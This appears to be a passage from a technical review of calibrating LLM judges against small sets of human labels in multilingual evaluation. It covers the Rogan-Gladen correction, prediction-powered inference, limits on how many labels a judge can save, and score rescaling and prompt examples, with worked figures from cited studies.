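Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one person's verdict per comparison, so we can't tell from their data how often a second person would have agreed. The Hindi and French annotators evidently used ties differently, since they declared a tie on naturalness in 2.5% of Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of French ones. The Hindi part also has only 20 questions, and the LLM judges date from 2025 or earlier.

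*The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and covered Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters, as many Indians type them. Native speakers gave each of 72 responses a score out of 12. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same responses, and its scores differed from theirs by about 4 points on average. The sample deliberately included many failures, each language had only one rater, and Opus or another model may do better with different instructions.

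The study also gives reason for caution about the first step of Chung and Freienthal's workflow. In 16 of its 142 Telugu responses, Qwen3.5 35B copied the English source text word for word. An automatic similarity metric gave these copies a perfect 1.00, while the model's actual Telugu responses averaged 0.67. Sharma and colleagues had to detect the copies separately and set their scores to zero.

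Some new benchmarks for Indian languages still rely on an LLM judge whose scores nobody has compared with human labels. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, uses Gemma 3 12B as its only judge. Stricter checks based on matching words ranked the models in the same order. However, according to the paper's limitations section, these checks can't confirm how accurate the judge is, and a comparison with human labels is still needed.

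## Calibrating a judge with a small set of human labels

The last step of Chung and Freienthal's workflow is to calibrate the judge if it correlates weakly with the experts. They don't say how, and "calibrate" can mean three different things:

| What changes | How | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| A model's average score | Use human labels to estimate how often the judge errs, then work back to the true average | Biased averages, and sometimes the ranking |
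| Individual scores | Shift or stretch the judge's scale to match people's | Cutoffs such as "reject below 3" |
| The judge | Add human-rated examples to its prompt, or train it on human ratings | Potentially any of its errors |

### Correcting an average

A judge that gives yes/no verdicts has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the share p that the judge accepts is

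p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The judge's acceptance rate includes both the good outputs it rightly accepts and the bad ones it wrongly accepts. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. It then accepts 87% of outputs from a model whose outputs are 95% good and 48% from a model whose outputs are 30% good, so it underrates the stronger model and overrates the weaker one.

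Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the weak model, this gives (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.30, the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges.

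The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. As J approaches 0, small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected score.

### How uncertain the corrected average is

The team has to estimate both rates from human labels, which makes the corrected score less certain. If the judge scores n outputs and the expert sample contains m₀ bad outputs and m₁ good ones, the standard error is about

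√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁) / J.

Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on the number of human labels. Lee and colleagues also adjust the rates slightly when computing the 95% interval, because small samples otherwise give intervals that are too narrow.

Suppose experts label 100 dialogues and find 84 coherent, as in the Estonian sample. A hypothetical judge accepts 76 of those 84 and rejects 12 of the 16 incoherent ones, so J is 0.65. Even if the judge then scores an unlimited number of new dialogues, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.049, or a margin of about ±10 points. The experts' figure of 84% has a margin of only about ±7 points, so the expert labels alone give a better estimate.

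Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is the better estimate. If half the outputs are good, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time. Any other split requires higher accuracy, such as about 90% when 84% of the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

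A team can also choose how to divide its labels between good and bad outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then aiming for

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)).

For the judge in the example, the rule gives 29 incoherent dialogues and 71 coherent ones. This split is no better than the 16 and 84 that the experts found in a random sample, because the rule is an approximation for judges that make few errors. An even split would be worse, raising the standard error from 0.049 to 0.055.

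The experts would need to label about 180 dialogues to find 29 incoherent ones, because nobody knows in advance which those are. The team could find them faster by labelling mostly dialogues that the judge rejected, but this distorts both error rates unless the team reweights the results. Planting faults in dialogues is also a quick way to get bad outputs, but planted faults are often easier to spot than natural ones, so the estimated specificity may be too high.

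Scales with more levels need more labels. To correct scores from 0 to 3, a team must estimate how often the judge gives each score to outputs that people scored 0, 1, 2 or 3. That means estimating 12 separate rates, compared with two for a yes/no question. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-level scale with 200 labels. The correction helped at the extremes but turned an overestimate of 22 items in one middle category into an underestimate of 20. With only 100 labels, asking the judge a yes/no question is more practical.

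### Why a shared correction can't repair a ranking

A team might estimate sensitivity and specificity once and use them for every model. The difference between two corrected scores is then

θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J.

If J is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of the models. Kendall's τ with the experts' ranking therefore stays the same, and a judge that failed the third step of the workflow will fail it again. Dividing by J also widens every gap between models, which makes a wrong ranking look more convincing.

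Only separate error rates for each model can change the order. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both models but catches far fewer of model A's bad outputs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the judge accepts | 80% | 70% |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% | 0.65 / 0.85 = 76% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.725 | 0.525 / 0.625 = 84% | 0.425 / 0.625 = 68% |

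When each system is corrected with its own rates, B is about a point ahead, but the shared correction widens A's lead from 10 points to 16. This could happen in Estonian if the judge missed literal translations from English and A produced most of them.

A one-point lead is too small to show that B is better, but the separate rates show that A's 10-point lead came from the judge. Estimating those rates takes many labels, though. If 16 incoherent dialogues come from six models, each model has only two or three, and changing one label could move the judge's specificity for that model by a third or more.

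### Testing separate corrections

Lee and colleagues checked whether correction improves rankings of six older models on Chatbot Arena. They repeatedly set aside 10% of the human-labelled comparisons to estimate the error rates and used the rest to rank the models. The table shows how often the judge's ranking exactly matched the human one:

| Judge | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
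| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% set aside | 61% | 75% |

Gemini's average τ before correction was 0.867, so it ranked exactly one pair of models in the wrong order every time. The correction often fixed that pair but introduced random errors, and the rankings that were still wrong had 1.3 wrong pairs on average.

GPT-4.1's ranking was already nearly right, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. A team should therefore correct a ranking only if it has evidence that the judge's errors differ between models and enough labels to measure the difference.

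Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can fail. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge read their reasoning with the final answer removed. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and took the shared rates from Qwen's answers alone, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma a new one without labels. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

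| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Shared correction | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 | −0.2 |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, which wrongly put Gemma behind in the raw scores. Dividing the raw gap by Qwen's J of 0.38 more than doubled it. This shared correction could not have changed the gap's sign, although Fiedler describes the result as a sign reversal. Correcting each model separately removed most of the error but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

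Some of the judge's apparent errors may have been justified. The judge was told to check whether the reasoning was sound, but the answer key recorded only the final letter. If a model guessed the right letter after bad reasoning and the judge rejected the answer, the rejection would count as an error and lower the judge's measured sensitivity.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. In biology, the difference was clearly not zero, which was a reason not to share the rates. In maths, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead, with an interval that excluded zero. An interval for the difference in J that includes zero is therefore not enough to show that sharing is safe. The check also requires labels for every model, which is much of the labelling that sharing was meant to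 avoid.

The same problem arises across languages. If a team uses a judge's error rates on plentiful English labels to correct the judge's Estonian scores, it assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both languages. The workflow is supposed to test that assumption.

A possible compromise is to use separate error rates for groups of outputs, such as short and long dialogues. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version in which those rates vary between groups. Separate rates will correct a ranking only if the differences between groups account for why the judge treats the models differently.

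### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct an average starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. In prediction-powered inference, the estimate is

human average on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average on the labelled outputs).

Suppose experts accept 84 of 100 dialogues, and the judge accepts 80 of the same 100 but only 78% of several thousand others. The labelled dialogues were probably a little better than usual, so the estimated expert acceptance rate for all dialogues should be slightly below 84%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.84 + (0.78 − 0.80) = 0.82, or 82%.

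The weight λ determines how far to trust the judge. Using the earlier judge, which accepted 76 of 84 coherent dialogues and rejected 12 of 16 incoherent ones, we can compare several weights. The last column gives the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

| λ | Method | Standard error | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human labels only | 0.037 | 100 |
| 0.55 | Best weight for this judge | 0.029 | 156 |
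| 1 | Original prediction-powered inference | 0.034 | 114 |
| 1.53 | Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.049 | 56 |

The last row uses λ = 1/J, which Fiedler shows is the same as the correction formula when the rates come from the same labels. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, estimates the best weight from the data. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to 0 and the team relies almost entirely on its human labels. The gain will be a little smaller in practice, because the estimated weight is not exactly right.

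Fiedler also compared PPI++ with the shared correction, using the same total number of labels but dividing them between the two models. In maths, PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, close to the true lead of 0.3. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval excluded the true value. The overestimate was nearly the same with the second judge, so Gemma probably did unusually well on the calibration questions.

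PPI++ needs human labels on a random sample of outputs from the model that the team is evaluating. The correction formula can also use a sample with a different share of good outputs, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. PPI++ is the better default for a team that labels new Estonian outputs from every model.

### How many labels a judge can save

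The figure of 156 equivalent labels follows from a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that with yes/no scores and random samples, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's on a model's outputs. In the example, ρ is 0.60, so the limit is 1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56. PPI++ reaches it when the judge scores enough outputs and the weight is right.

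They also proved that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model produces good outputs, ρ² is at most 0.5. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs it scores.

Suppose 84 of 100 dialogues are coherent and the judge makes 16 mistakes. In the best case, it rejects all 16 incoherent dialogues along with 16 coherent ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, and 100 human labels used with the judge are worth only 168 without it. If it instead accepts all 16 incoherent dialogues, it accepts everything and saves no labels, although it still agrees with the experts 84% of the time.

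Dorner and colleagues measured how much an LLM judge can reduce the number of human labels needed, using multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. With yes/no verdicts, the judge cut the number by less than half, except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the reduction was still less than half when the judge was weaker than the model it was evaluating.

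A judge can save more human labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. This is likely when a recent judge evaluates a small model, or when checking an answer is much easier than writing one. The upper bound on the value of each label rises in proportion, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four labels used without a judge.

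A calibrated judge reduces the number of human labels needed to rank similar models, but the number remains large. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 840 labels per model without a judge, about 540 with the judge in the example, and 420 with a judge that halved the requirement. No calibration of this kind can reliably rank six similar models with about 17 labels per model.

### Rescaling individual scores

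If a judge is consistently too generous, rescaling its scores may be enough. The simplest method uses the human-rated items to fit a straight line from the judge's scores to the human ratings, then replaces each judge score with a + b × the old score. This can make a cutoff such as "reject below 3" usable, but if b is positive, it doesn't change the ranking of the outputs or of the models' average scores.

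Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on their community health answers, fitting a separate line for each of four criteria. They then measured the correlation with human scores across all four criteria together. Calibration can change this correlation because it shifts each criterion's scores by a different amount.

| Human-rated items | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no rescaling) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
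| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

Rescaling with few items made both judges worse. Below about 40 items, the 95% intervals for the correlation included zero. One likely reason is that the fitted line can slope the wrong way. If the true correlation is 0.13, a sample of 20 items will give a negative slope more than a quarter of the time, and rescaling then reverses the order of the judge's scores.

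Even with 160 labeled items, calibration barely improved Sarvam-M and did not improve Gemma. A judge that already agreed better with people would need fewer items to fit the line, but a team with 100 labels and a weak judge shouldn't expect rescaling to improve the correlation.

### Changing the judge with examples or training

Improving the judge's verdicts requires changing how it scores. Mukherjee and colleagues tested several methods on three open-weight models, using answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. These are the correlations with human scores for the best version of each:

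| Method | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.011 |
| Human-rated examples in the prompt | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.019 |
| Training on human scores | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.098 |
| Training on scores, then preferences | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.107 |
| Trained model with examples in the prompt | 0.184 | not tested | not tested |

Training mainly made the judges use more of the scale. Their scores varied about a third as much as people's before training and slightly more than people's afterwards. For accuracy, the spread grew to more than twice that of the human scores. The correlation for completeness fell from 0.134 to 0.079, so a judge can get worse on one criterion even when the overall figure improves.

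Mukherjee and colleagues split the change in each judge's scores into parts, measured in squared distance. At most 3.5% of the change was towards the human scores. For Sarvam-M and Gemma, 17–30% exaggerated differences already present in the judge's scores. Most of the rest was unrelated to the human scores or to those existing differences.

The paper concludes that training spreads out a judge's scores without aligning them with people's. This is a little too strong, since training raised the three models' average correlation from 0.08 to 0.13. The angle it reports as barely changing measures the worst-matched combination of criteria, so it can stay near 90° while the overall correlation improves. But the gains were small given that training took 5,683 human scores and 2,935 preference judgements.

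Putting examples in the prompt takes far fewer resources than training the judge. The prompt included up to three human-rated answers per language and criterion, at most 36 ratings in all, chosen to include different scores where possible. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the result for the trained version of Sarvam-M with examples, but the untrained model with examples reached the same 0.184. The trained version's only clear advantage was that it improved on all four criteria, while the untrained one did not improve on completeness.

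Examples also helped Gemma but hardly changed Aya, so a team needs to test whether they help its own judge. Even a correlation of 0.184 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the human scores. Such a judge is a poor choice for filtering individual answers, no matter how noisy the human scores are.

Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt is the most practical first change for a team with 100 labels. The team should test the new judge only on the remaining labelled outputs, which needs no further human work. If the team tries many prompts and keeps the best, it should confirm the result on newly labelled outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues chose the best version of each judge using the same 405 answers on which they report its correlation, so even 0.184 may be slightly too high.
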